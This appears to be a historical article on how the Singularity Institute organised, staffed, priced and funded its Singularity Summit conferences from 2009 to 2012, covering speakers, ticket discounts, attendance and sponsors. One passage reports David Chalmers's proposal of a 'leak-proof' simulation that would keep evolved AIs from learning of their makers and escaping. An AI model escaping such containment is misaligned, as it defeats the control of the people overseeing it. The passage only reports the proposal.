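# How the Singularity Institute produced and paid for the Singularity Summit, 2009 to 2012

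## The Summit and the people who produced it

The Singularity Summit was an annual public conference on science, technology and the future. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American nonprofit, held it from 2006 to 2012. In a typical year about 25 speakers gave talks over two days, on artificial intelligence (AI) but also on robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine. The "Singularity" in the name is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, in computers or in augmented humans. *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), the Kurzweil Library's announcement of the last Summit, credits that definition to the novelist Vernor Vinge.

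Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the institute in 2000. At first they meant to build a safe AI themselves. In their first tax filing, they said their purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. By August 2011 the aim had widened. The mission in the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) was to "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society".

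The worry behind that sentence starts from the observation that machines overtake people in one field after another. Once machines are better than people at designing AI, they can improve their own design, and the improved machines can do the same again. The institute called this process an "intelligence explosion". It might greatly increase well-being if the machines had stable and beneficial goals, but might be a catastrophe otherwise. The institute regarded itself as the only organisation working to prevent such a catastrophe. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its website now carries many of its older posts and newsletters under that name.

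Some of the Summit's talks, such as those on regenerating mice and electric cars, did not obviously serve the institute's mission. In its 2011 plan, the institute listed the Summit under gathering people and money, not under research. It kept the conference among its top priorities for 2011 and 2012 because the Summit spread the institute's message, raised funds and sometimes brought in a new researcher.

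The institute founded the Summit in 2006 with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, and Peter Thiel, the investor and co-founder of PayPal, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. The first edition took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Thiel had just matched $100,000 in donations to the institute, and had joined its board of advisors in February. Tyler Emerson, the executive director since 2004, helped to open that edition and the next, held in the San Francisco Bay Area on 8 and 9 September 2007. The third took place in San Jose on 25 October 2008. One of its speakers, the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha, thanked the organisers Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein and Jonas Lamis (Modha (2009), in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*). A biography on the website World Transformed also lists Michael Anissimov, later the institute's media director, as co-creator of the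 concept in 2005, but the institute's own account of the founding does not. Emerson left early in 2009, and other people did most of the work on the four remaining editions.

| Edition | Dates | City | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3–4 October | New York | Kaufmann Hall, 92nd Street Y |
| 2010 | 14–15 August | San Francisco | Hyatt Regency |
| 2011 | 15–16 October | New York | 92nd Street Y |
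| 2012 | 13–14 October | San Francisco | Masonic Center |

### The staff under Vassar

Michael Vassar introduced himself as the institute's new president in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), posted on 16 February. He had a business degree and came from an online music licensing firm he had founded. He had supported the institute informally since its early days and had helped arrange the matching funds for its 2007 appeal. He told volunteers, donors and would-be researchers to write to him instead of Emerson. Most of the post concerned research, and the Summit was the only existing success he named as something to build on.

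That left him less than eight months to put on a conference in a city where the Summit had never been. He did much of the public-facing work himself. In July 2009 the Singularity Institute (2009) issued a press release for the New York edition that named Vassar, the institute's president, as the only contact. More than 800 people came in October, Forbes (2009) reported. Later that month the podcaster Stephen Euin Cobb interviewed Vassar and Anissimov as organisers of the event, and described Vassar as the person responsible for organising it (Cobb (2009), in *October 21, 2009 Episode*). Vassar also appeared on stage, giving the introduction in 2009 and a talk in 2010, and in 2011 he debated the economist Tyler Cowen on whether technological progress had stalled.

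Anissimov was the institute's advocacy director in 2004 and became its media director early in 2009. According to a biographical entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, he co-organised the Summit from 2009 to 2012. That would make him the only person besides Vassar with a documented part in the 2009 edition, and the only one credited for all four. How he divided the work with the others is unclear. His title suggests he handled the press, and the institute could point to a good deal of coverage in these years, including a front-page article in *TIME*.

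On 17 July 2009 Thomas McCabe helped publicize the New York edition by sending its announcement to SL4, a mailing list on which Yudkowsky and others had discussed superintelligent AI since 2000 (McCabe (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*). The same text appeared on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, and a notice for the San Francisco edition followed there in 2010. Vassar's post of February 2009 lists McCabe among the people building a piece of forecasting software for the institute, so the institute seems to have asked whoever was available to help with the conference.

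Amy Willey (later Amy Willey Labenz) became the Summit's main producer, but the date she took on the role is uncertain. According to Timelines, she started as an intern in September 2009, a few weeks at most before the New York edition opened. In November she uncovered an embezzlement at the institute, which made her chief compliance officer in December, partly for that reason. She became chief operating officer in April 2010 and was executive producer of the Summits from 2010 to 2012. Much of this chronology rests on what Willey Labenz herself told Timelines in May 2022. The earliest document from the period that lists her as chief operating officer dates from February 2011.

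Later sources agree on the outline of her role. *Meet the team*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity where she later led the events team, describes her as the institute's former chief operating officer and the Summit's executive producer, but gives no years. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), which marked her departure, credits her with organising the Summit "in 2010, 2011, and 2012". Farewell notices tend to be generous with credit, so the omission of 2009 suggests that she did not organise that year's Summit. She arrived as an intern that September and may well have helped in the last weeks of preparation, but no record from the time confirms it. On the available evidence, Vassar was responsible for the 2009 Summit.

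The document of February 2011 is a set of notes by Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities for donors. Karnofsky had interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute about its work and its finances, and Murray and Willey then went over his notes and made a few corrections. He recorded the pay of four full-time employees:

| Employee | Work | Approximate pay per year |
|---|---|---|
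| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research and writing | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar | President | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey | Chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon | Research and academic outreach | $36,000 |

These are round numbers from a conversation, and GiveWell published them as rough estimates. They total $226,000, a little under half of the roughly $500,000 that the institute then spent in a year. Nobody on the list worked on the Summit alone. Willey looked after operations for the whole organisation, and Vassar was trying to start a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as nutrition. Anissimov is not on the list, so either he worked on other terms or the people in the conversation left him out. Only two or three permanent staff had any standing responsibility for the conference, which drew hundreds of paying visitors.

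They probably divided the work loosely. The institute's strategic plan of August 2011 still listed "a job description and temporally defined goals" for every member of staff as something to introduce. That may be one reason why three people can each claim to have organised the Summit and why the sources seldom describe what each of them did.

### Fellows and volunteers

A changing group of people worked alongside the paid staff for little or no pay. The institute began a summer intern program in 2008. In 2009 it set up the Visiting Fellows program, which brought people to live and work with it for weeks or months. One participant in the summer of 2009 worked on that year's Summit website. By early 2011 Murray was running the Fellows program, which cost about $15,000 a month. He and two researchers each received room, board and $1,500 a month, and the others received only room and board.

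Murray told Karnofsky that the Fellows were currently modelling how an AI might be made friendly and working on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilisations. He did not mention the Summit, and it would be a mistake to think of the Fellows as conference staff. He valued the programme mainly as a way to bring interesting people into contact with the institute, and he thought it had almost paid for itself in donations.

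The institute hired some of its unpaid workers. Louie Helm, who gave out discount codes for the 2011 Summit, had volunteered for a long time before becoming director of development at the end of that summer. Luke Muehlhauser arrived in April 2011 as an unpaid Visiting Fellow, after Helm persuaded him to apply, and soon spent more than a hundred hours writing the strategic plan with his colleagues. The institute hired him as a researcher at the same time as Helm.

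### The change of leadership and the 2012 edition

In November 2011, a month after the second New York edition, the board made Muehlhauser executive director. He explained the change to supporters in a recorded talk, *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. Vassar was starting a company in personalised medicine and had proposed some months earlier to give up his salary. The institute needed someone to run it, and Muehlhauser was "the favorite choice for the job". Vassar would keep the title of president because he would go on meeting people and promoting the mission for the institute. Murray had already resigned at the end of the summer to pursue his own business.

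Vassar therefore remained president for a short while after he stopped managing the institute. He held the title until January 2012, according to *Michael Vassar*, his contributor page on Edge, a website for essays by scientists and other thinkers. He had been the Summit's public face since 2009 and now no longer worked for its owner, though he was still on the institute's board a year later. The institute's list of recorded talks for 2012 includes one by Muehlhauser and none by Vassar.

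The people producing the conference changed much less. Six months before the 2012 Summit, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012), "Amy" was continuing her work on the event and "Michael" had launched its new website. The report uses only first names. Michael was also redesigning the newsletter and preparing the annual report, work that fits Anissimov, the media director, far better than Vassar, who had given up his salary by then. So Willey produced the 2012 Summit, as she had the previous two, working with Anissimov under a new executive director.

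A few weeks afterwards, Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that over 600 people had come to the Masonic Center. The organisers had left more time in the schedule for visitors to meet one another, which he thought everyone had loved. He thanked "dozens of staff members, contractors, and volunteers" and admitted to several weeks of lost sleep. He did not break that number down, but most of them must have been contractors and volunteers who came in for the event, because the institute did not have dozens of employees.

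In the same newsletter, Malo Bourgon, the project manager who was recruiting volunteers, wrote that the institute as a whole had "hundreds of hours of work we just can't afford to do each month". Until then, most volunteers had worked separately, each with a different member of staff. The institute now moved them to an online platform that awarded points for finished tasks and let them see what others were doing. The platform came too late to have mattered much for the October Summit, but volunteers did help with the work that remained afterward. Ethan Dickinson, for example, transcribed videos of the 2012 talks.

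The Summit already belonged to Singularity University, a separate educational organisation, when the Singularity Institute thanked Dickinson in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Willey left the staff around the end of the year. In the notice of the sale, the institute thanked everyone who had helped make the conference a success and named two of them, "past SI president Michael Vassar" and "Summit organizer Amy Willey".

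## Choosing the city, the programme and the speakers

In the announcement that McCabe passed on in July 2009, Vassar said the Summit was moving from California to New York because this "opens up the Singularity Summit to the East Coast and also to Europe". He also promised a wider programme with more philosophy, especially on consciousness and mind uploading (transferring a person's mind to a computer). The programme would also cover life extension, quantum computing, brain-machine interfaces, forecasting and the future of the scientific method.

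The speaker list fits that plan. Ned Seeman and Gary Marcus came from New York University, Ed Boyden from MIT and William Dickens from Northeastern University. Anders Sandberg worked in Oxford and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano. It is harder to say whether many Europeans were in the audience. Ari Schulman, who reported live from the hall in October 2009 for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, had lunch with a Briton, but the man lived on Long Island.

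David Orban called the event "a resounding success" and described a crowded hall. His review appeared on the website Singularity Hub, and Andy Ross reprinted an edited version in *Singularity Summit 2009*, a page of talks and press reports. Orban was not a detached reviewer, because Vassar had invited him to record conversations with the speakers, as he told readers beforehand in *Singularity Summit 09 coming up in New York* (Orban 2009). Still, turnout was good enough to make his verdict on the move to New York look sound.

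From 2009 on, according to MIRI, the Summit alternated between New York and the Bay Area, presumably because the Singularity Institute wanted to keep both audiences. In its August 2011 plan, the institute also considered expanding abroad, for example to Australia, if such events could pay for themselves. *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012), a press release on RoboticsTomorrow, advertised the Summit as being in its sixth year of "bi-coastal annual conferences", which was an exaggeration, since the first three editions were all held in California.

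### The 2009 programme

The Singularity Institute highlighted eight speakers in its July press release for the New York edition. It listed Kurzweil first and the philosopher David Chalmers second. The others included Thiel, Aubrey de Grey, who studies the biology of ageing, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his work on expert political judgement. None of the eight was on the institute's staff. By the end of September, Tetlock had dropped out, and the programme included two speakers the press release had not mentioned, the mathematical software developer Stephen Wolfram and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter.

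A visitor who planned to attend as many sessions as possible copied the full schedule into a blog post, *Conference sessions* (2009):

| Session | Talks | Panels and conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning | Anna Salamon on the intelligence explosion; Sandberg and Randal Koene on brain emulation; Itamar Arel and Ben Goertzel on general AI; Stuart Hameroff on consciousness; Michael Nielsen on quantum computing; Seeman on DNA | None |
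| Saturday afternoon | Schmidhuber on curiosity; Gary Drescher on cooperation; Chalmers on simulation; Boyden on brain engineering; Hutter on intelligent agents; Dickens on cognitive ability; Kurzweil on exponential growth | Wolfram and the novelist Gregory Benford |
| Sunday morning | Bela Nagy on forecasting; Gary Wolf on the "petaflop macroscope"; Nielsen on scientific networks; Robin Hanson on experts; Benford on longevity; Kurzweil on critics of the Singularity; Brad Templeton on electric cars | Wolf, Nielsen and Hanson on scientific method |
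| Sunday afternoon | Marcus on the fallible mind; Thiel on macroeconomics; de Grey on longevity; Yudkowsky on biases and giant risks; Salamon on knowing what matters | Thiel and two others on venture capital; Yudkowsky, de Grey and Thiel |

That makes 27 talks and four panels or conversations, besides a five-minute introduction by Vassar. Most speakers had 20 to 30 minutes. Saturday's last speaker, Kurzweil, was not due on stage until 6:30 p.m., nine and a half hours after Vassar opened the programme. The institute had tried short slots a year earlier at the one-day edition in San Jose, for which *singularity summit 2008* (2008), a notice by someone at the institute, advertised "Lots of speakers talking for short periods". The panels on Sunday partly made up for the short slots. Wolf, Nielsen and Hanson each spoke for 20 minutes and then took questions together, and Thiel went straight from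 his own talk to the panel on venture capital.

The institute's own people gave only three talks, but these presented its case at the start and end of the summit. Salamon spoke first on Saturday and last on Sunday, and Yudkowsky had half an hour within the last 80 minutes on Sunday. Goertzel's talk could count as a fourth, since the July announcement listed him as the institute's director of research, but the schedule gave only his company, Novamente.

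In her opening talk, according to *Popular Science*, Salamon argued that brains have a finite capacity and that people will build machines to solve the problems beyond it. If those machines have different goals from humans, she said, machines and people may compete for the same resources. She wanted work to start at once on building helpful goals into the basic design of AI. Her closing talk was about strategy in general. According to *The New Atlantis*, she said that people tend to act from roles instead of goals. For example, they spend four years in medical school because being a doctor matters to them, without first looking up what different careers pay.

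Chalmers did the most to deliver the philosophy Vassar had promised. According to *Popular Science*, he doubted that copying a brain would be the way to superhuman AI, and proposed evolving programs inside a simulated world and selecting the cleverest. The simulation would have to be "leak-proof", so that nothing inside could learn of the people outside too early and escape. Once the programs were as intelligent as their makers, an intelligence explosion could follow. People would then have to merge with the machines, live alongside them as a lower form of life or switch them off. Chalmers preferred merging, by replacing a person's neurons one at a time with digital parts while the person stayed awake.

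Schulman considered this by far the best talk of the first day. He liked few of the others. He wrote in The New Atlantis that most were dry and technical, too short to give more than an overview yet too detailed for the audience to absorb. Many speakers seemed to him to have adapted a talk from elsewhere, adding a little about the Singularity at either end. On Sunday he skipped the first short talks, which he thought peripheral. The moderator of the next panel, on the scientific method, opened by wondering whether scientists should drop their own research and work on AI, and the audience applauded when he suggested retraining them.

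In his closing verdict, which the blogger Al Fin quoted in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), he called the Summit "rather conventional" but said it ran "impeccably on schedule", except for Kurzweil. Many visitors seemed happiest in the breaks, when they could gather round the famous speakers, but a programme of 27 talks left little time for that. The extra time for meeting people in 2012 would have suited them.

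Kurzweil's exception amounted to twenty minutes. He was scheduled to speak on the exponential growth of information technology, but on Saturday evening he told the audience he would just respond to the other speakers, and he overran his slot. He also had a special position outside the hall. In September the blog Weird Things (2009) published an exchange in which Vassar objected to the suggestion that one of Kurzweil's organisations was behind the Summit. The blogger answered that Kurzweil sat on the institute's board and that he and Thiel were prominent in all the advertising, and asked why Vassar didn't advertise all the speakers if he wanted more distance.

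Vassar was right about who ran the event, but the advertising made it easy to get this wrong. Kurzweil was also a director, but for most of that time he did not know it, according to a comment Muehlhauser left under JoshuaFox's *The Singularity Wars* (2013). Muehlhauser had joined later and was going by the minutes of board meetings. He blamed a miscommunication between Kurzweil and Emerson.

### Later programmes and the search for speakers

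Biology and neuroscience took up much of the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. Its AI speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who later founded DeepMind. Hassabis spoke on combining neuroscience with machine learning, and Legg on measuring intelligence in any kind of system.

In 2011 the institute had a news event to build on. In February Watson, a computer system made by IBM, had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. One of them, Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row in 2004, gave the keynote in New York in October on what it was like to lose to a machine. David Ferrucci and Dan Cerutti of IBM discussed Watson and its commercial uses, and Kurzweil talked about what remained to be done before a machine could pass for human in conversation. The 25 speakers also included the cosmologist Max Tegmark, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the investment writer John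 Mauldin. Yudkowsky's talk on open problems in friendly AI was the programme's most direct statement of the institute's research.

The 2012 edition had two broad themes, "Minds and Machines" and "Emerging Technologies and Science", according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit San Francisco, Oct 13/14* (2012). Its best-known speakers came from psychology. Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on judgement, took questions on stage, and Steven Pinker presented a history of violence. Temple Grandin, known for her work on autism and animal welfare, spoke about different ways of thinking. Muehlhauser (2012), in *September 2012 Newsletter*, also pointed to Linda Avey, co-founder of the genomics company 23andMe, and told supporters the event offered "fantastic opportunities for networking".

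This programme was still changing a few months before the event. The June press release listed Cowen and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun as confirmed, but neither is on MIRI's list of recorded talks for 2012. Kahneman is on that list but was not named in June.

The institute's staff gave fewer talks over the four years. MIRI's lists show three in 2009, two in 2010 and one in each of the last two years, plus Vassar's debate with Cowen in 2011. These counts exclude Vassar's introduction and any talks by Goertzel. The lists are not quite complete (Seeman's 2009 talk is missing), but the decline is clear enough. In 2012 Muehlhauser spoke on the promise and peril of the Singularity, and Yudkowsky did not speak.

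Little evidence survives of how the institute approached outside speakers. In its 2011 plan, it wrote that its "track record of prestigious speakers" made it easier to recruit popular speakers, and named Kurzweil, the Google researcher Peter Norvig and Wolfram among others. Its lists of talks partly support this. Kurzweil appeared every year from 2006 to 2012. Norvig, Hanson, Vinge and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had all spoken at earlier summits before they appeared in 2012.

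In *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)* (2009), Yudkowsky told readers of the forum Less Wrong that the organisers were "really trying to raise the intellectual level this year". He recommended Chalmers, Drescher and Hanson, and listed Kurzweil and Thiel among "the usual suspects". One reader proposed the logician Raymond Smullyan and another the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who both lived within reach of New York, but neither was on the programme. Another reader thought the Summit should above all impress capable people who knew nothing of the subject, such as the heads of mainstream companies.

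It is unclear whether the institute paid its speakers. In a forum discussion of the 2011 ticket price, one commenter guessed that it paid all of them, but called this outside speculation. Another did not know whether any of the famous ones spoke for free. The answer matters for estimating what a famous speaker was worth to the institute, because paying Kahneman or Pinker their usual fee would have cost much more than paying only for their travel.

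The institute claimed in its 2011 plan that the Summit had a benefit besides ticket sales, because Chalmers, Steve Omohundro and James Miller had gone on to produce work relevant to its mission after speaking there. Chalmers is a good example. He spoke in 2009 and afterwards published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, which brought the intelligence explosion to the attention of other philosophers. Omohundro is a weaker example. His 2007 talk was already about the nature of self-improving AI, so the Summit may have given him an audience for work he would have done anyway.

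### What the famous speakers proved

Before he spoke at the 2009 Summit, Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described his doubts about the programme in *Singularity PR Dupes*. Most of the distinguished speakers would talk on their usual topics. Only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Salamon would address the controversial claims directly, and all three were in favour. Hanson expected to be the only speaker on the other side, and then only on some claims and in passing. The organisers seemed to him to be gaining credibility for their ideas from people who would not discuss them, and he asked how fair that was.

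Hanson was wrong about Chalmers, who took up the central claims in detail. Judging by Schulman's complaint about recycled talks, he was mostly right about most of the others. Kurzweil, who believed in the Singularity, even gave the talk on its critics. A commenter who had helped set up the event replied that accepting an invitation to speak implied little or no agreement with the organisers, only that they had enough status for people of the speaker's rank to engage with them. The commenter came close to accepting Hanson's description but saw nothing wrong with it. Another reader was surprised that Hanson did not applaud, since a higher standing for futurism would help his own career.

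When Karnofsky interviewed the institute in February 2011, he accepted that unfriendly AI could threaten human existence but doubted that the institute could do much about it. He said that many impressive people had loose connections with it, such as speaking at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. The institute named Thiel and Tallinn as its two most impressive endorsers. Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, had found no one and had become a donor. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn and thought that talking to him might change his own mind.

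They spoke by telephone in May, and Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript. Tallinn, a programmer himself, vouched for the team's intelligence and its grasp of the problem. He admitted that he knew only part of its research, and he thought its most important contribution was pointing out the danger at all. He valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread these ideas. His endorsement did not come from speaking there, since his first listed talk was in October 2011, after he had become a supporter. Thiel was a founder of the conference, so neither man's support shows that giving a talk there would convince an outside expert.

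A year later, Karnofsky (2012) used recordings of the Summit as evidence against the institute. He wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he had watched Thiel and Kurzweil speak there and that both seemed to disagree with the institute. Thiel appeared to want faster innovation in general, whereas the institute expected advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel had asked the audience to vote on which of seven futures worried them most, and one option was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, which offers some support for Karnofsky's reading. Kurzweil seemed to look for safety in transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that the two might support the institute because of the Summit itself, and said that a clear statement from either would shift his view somewhat.

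In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser defended the conference by its results. He called it "mainstream-aimed" and credited it with bringing in people who later made significant contributions, such as Chalmers and Tomer Kagan, who had become a donor and board member. This is a better argument than the list of famous names, because a speaker or visitor who later contributes has done more than agree to appear. Two people are few for seven years of conferences, though he offered them only as examples.

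Some supporters had never been comfortable with the arrangement. JoshuaFox, who had followed the institute since 2005, described the Summit in 2013 as a way of getting "geek heroes" to tacitly endorse the institute's seriousness, if not its views. He thought the Summit's subject matter had always been off-topic. In the comments, a donor writing as Larks agreed and found it bizarre that the institute had given stage time to people "who didn't really agree with us". Larks expected to donate more now that the institute had given up the conference.

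## Selling tickets and finding sponsors

The first Summit, at Stanford in 2006, was free to attend. A commenter under *singularity summit 2008* wrote that it cost $110,000, which the institute and its sponsors covered. The following year Emerson charged $50 for two days, including a reserved seat, two lunches and a Saturday night reception. He told the SL4 mailing list that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars, and that he had kept the price low to bring in a large audience (Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*). The same commenter wrote that the tickets raised about $50,000, which at full price means about 1,000 buyers.

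The best-known study of the institute's finances, *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011), contradicts itself about when the Summit first charged fees. Brandon Reinhart, a Less Wrong reader with no ties to the institute, worked through its tax filings and wrote that the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge fees and accept sponsorship. But he also found programme income in 2007, and the Summit was the only programme he knew of that earned any. The $50 tickets explain that income, so his date for the first fees is a year late. His date for sponsorship is two years late if the commenter was right about 2006.

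Reinhart took the date from the 2008 notice. Its author asked readers not to be angry that registration "costs actual money this year", and added that the institute had run free events before. The author explained that earlier Summits had succeeded with the media but not as fundraisers, so Emerson and his colleagues were trying something different. "Actual money" presumably meant a price high enough to leave a surplus.

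The 2008 summit also had fewer seats to sell. Klein (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, gave a limit of 500 for the one-day event in San Jose. Thiel and other donors promised two dollars for every dollar of registration fees, so each ticket would bring the institute three times its price. The 2008 ticket price is unclear. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, reported for Forbes that a weekend ticket in New York cost $498 in 2009, ten times the price two years before.

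### Prices and attendance

| Edition | Ticket price | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Free | Not known |
| 2007 | $50 | About 1,000, judging by ticket sales |
| 2008 | Not known | Limit of 500 |
| 2009 | $498 | More than 800 |
| 2010 | $485, $585 or $685, depending on the date | Not known; 1,100 seats |
| 2011 | $485, probably after a $100 discount | Over 700 expected |
| 2012 | Not known | Over 600 |

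Of the attendance figures for the last four Summits, only those for 2009 and 2012 date from after the event. Flavorwire's *Man vs. Machine* (2009), an article on a culture website, also reports that over 800 people attended in New York, paying "over 400 bucks". But it shares whole phrases with the Forbes article, so its figure is probably not an independent count.

In its August 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute claimed "about 1,000 attendees" for its annual conference. The figure may be based on the 2010 edition, the latest at the time, which was held in a hotel ballroom with room for 1,100. Reinhart had heard that it was the largest edition so far. Some weeks after the plan appeared, the organisers announced that over 700 people would attend the coming edition in New York, but such forecasts could be too high. In June 2012 the organisers promised over 800 "thought leaders" in a press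 release on RoboticsTomorrow, and a little over 600 people came.

Attendance therefore seems to have fallen in the Summit's last two years. The claim on MIRI's page that the Summit "regularly attracts over 800" people fits 2009 and perhaps 2010, but not 2012.

### Finding buyers

As far as the sources show, the organisers had little money for advertising and relied on press releases, discounts and other people's websites. Kurzweil said in a 2008 press release that "each year's conference is better than the last", and the organisers reused the quotation in 2009. The Singularity Institute's *The Singularity Summit* (2009), the website for the New York edition, offered visitors banners and logos and had a page headed "Spread the Word".

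*Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)*, Yudkowsky's notice on Less Wrong, offered discounts to supporters who promoted the Summit through referrals or mentions on their blogs, as well as to students and anyone who registered before 20 August. One reader asked whether a banner on his blog would really earn him $50 even though hardly anyone read it.

Vassar offered a larger discount through Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist whose blog had a sizable readership. In September, Aaronson told his readers that they could get half off the registration fee by mentioning his blog (Aaronson (2009), in *The Singularity*). He called Vassar a friend and admitted that the offer appealed to his vanity, though he could not attend. A half-price offer three weeks before the event suggests that seats were still easy to get. It also means that multiplying $498 by 800 would overstate the institute's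 ticket revenue.

One of the first commenters under Aaronson's post misunderstood the offer and complained about the fees at Singularity University, which charged $25,000 for a nine-week course. Another commenter had to explain that a different organisation ran the Summit.

The institute made its discounts more systematic in 2010. McCabe (2010) listed the prices in *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation*, posted on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog about a week before the first deadline. A ticket cost $485 until 1 July, $585 until the end of July and $685 after that. Students paid $100 less at any stage. Visitors also got $100 off for each non-student they referred who paid full price. People who had given the institute at least $1,000 could ask for a discount too.

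Discounts could be combined. A student who registered in June had a ticket price of $385, and four successful referrals took off another $400, so the student could attend for free. This was a good deal for the institute, which gave up one $385 ticket and sold four at $485.

McCabe also told readers that a ticket was "a tax-deductible donation to SIAI", and that almost all of it would support research and academic work. Both claims look overstated. Under US tax law, people who get something in return for a payment to a charity can normally deduct only the part above its value, and a seat at a two-day conference has value. In its filings, the institute reported the Summit's fees as program service revenue, which is earned income, rather than as gifts. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2011 plan. The institute wrote there that the Summit was only "beginning to yield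 a profit", so most of the ticket money must have been spent on the conference itself.

The other attraction was the people who attended. McCabe promised that they would be "among the smartest and most ambitious people you'll ever meet". In July 2010, Anissimov wrote on an events website, "The Singularity Summit is where Founders meet" (Anissimov (2010), in *Singularity Summit 2010*). This pitch was aimed at people with money or companies, and it reached some of them. At lunch in New York in 2009, Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London for the weekend because they thought the Singularity vital to their long-term investments.

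### The complaint about the price

In September 2011, Louie Helm offered Less Wrong readers $100 off tickets to the New York Summit with the code LW2011, and invited anyone with a blog to write to him for their own code. He did not mention the ticket price, and one reader found the omission conspicuous.

Another reader replied that "even at $485" he could not persuade his family to come. The "even" suggests that $485 was the discounted price, which would make the full price $585, the same as the previous year's middle rate. Nobody in the discussion confirmed this, so $485 may have been the price before the discount.

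A reader asked why the Summit was so much more expensive than a weekend at Comic-Con or Otakon, two large fan conventions that usually cost less than $100, or NECSS, a conference on science and scepticism that charged $65. Someone, perhaps Helm, who had posted the offer, answered for the institute as "we". This person wrote that the Summit had better-known speakers than NECSS or the smaller fan conventions. It did not yet have much corporate sponsorship, or paid booths like those at Comic-Con, though the institute was working on that. The writer also wanted to talk to the people who ran NECSS, and said the institute learned more each year about cutting its expenses.

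Fan conventions can raise a lot of money by renting booths to dealers. One reader remembered about 100 dealers at Otakon, each renting about three spaces at around $750 each. That would bring in $225,000 before ticket sales, though the reader thought most of it was spent on the dealers' room itself. Big fan conventions can also spread their fixed costs over many more people than the Summit ever had.

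The price gap with NECSS is harder to explain, because NECSS was more like the Summit and cost about a seventh as much. Famous speakers may account for part of the gap, depending on what the institute paid them. Another reader gave a simpler reason, that fan conventions tend to run at cost while the institute used the Summit to raise money. The reply on the institute's behalf did not mention the fundraising, although the 2008 notice had done so openly.

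### Sponsors and donors

The fullest list of backers is in the institute's press release for the 2008 summit, which named 15 partners. Several belonged to people already involved. Clarium Capital was Thiel's investment firm, KurzweilAI.net was Kurzweil's website and Novamente was Goertzel's company. Another partner was the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions and whose chairman, Peter Diamandis, spoke at the summit. Cartmell Holdings presumably belonged to Brian Cartmell, who had given the institute $75,000 in 2007.

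A partner did not have to be a paying sponsor. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, advertised the event in *Singularity Summit 02008* (2008) to its members, who got 15 per cent off. The foundation may have supplied publicity but no money. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, another listed partner, could have had a similar arrangement.

The available sources name no sponsor for the four Summits from 2009 to 2012 and give no price for a sponsorship. There was some sponsorship, since the 2009 website had a page for partners and a space for a "Lead Partner", and Reinhart wrote that income from sponsors and registrations together had kept pace with the Summit's rising costs. But after five Summits, companies still seem to have been contributing little. In August 2011 "Gain corporate sponsors" was still the first item under the Summit in the institute's plan, and the reply about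 ticket prices a few weeks later gives the same impression.

Individual donors gave far more, but to the institute rather than the event. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000 and Robert Zahra $123,000, according to Reinhart. Forbes and Flavorwire both mentioned Thiel's donations in their reports on the 2009 Summit, so readers could easily have mistaken him for its sponsor. He came closest to sponsoring a Summit in 2008, when he helped match the registration fees, but this was still a gift, and it depended on ticket sales.

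The institute itself had trouble separating Summit payments from donations, because its PayPal records mixed the two. Someone there had to go through thousands of records by hand to list the people who had given at least $1,000. This was evidently Anissimov, whose address appears under the list, and he explained the problem in a comment on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an early draft of Reinhart's study.

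### Meeting and watching for free

People who could not pay could still take part by meeting other Less Wrong readers who had come for the Summit. Dozens attended such a meetup in New York in 2009, according to *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010). Beforehand, a reader who worked with the institute had offered to help people short of money share hotel rooms and cars.

In 2010 the meetup's organisers planned to keep it going for the whole Summit, in a room next to the lobby with a sign on the door. One reader who could not afford to register asked whether he could come anyway. A room outside the hall would have made that easy, and the meetup offered much of what the $685 ticket did for someone who mainly wanted to talk to Yudkowsky's readers.

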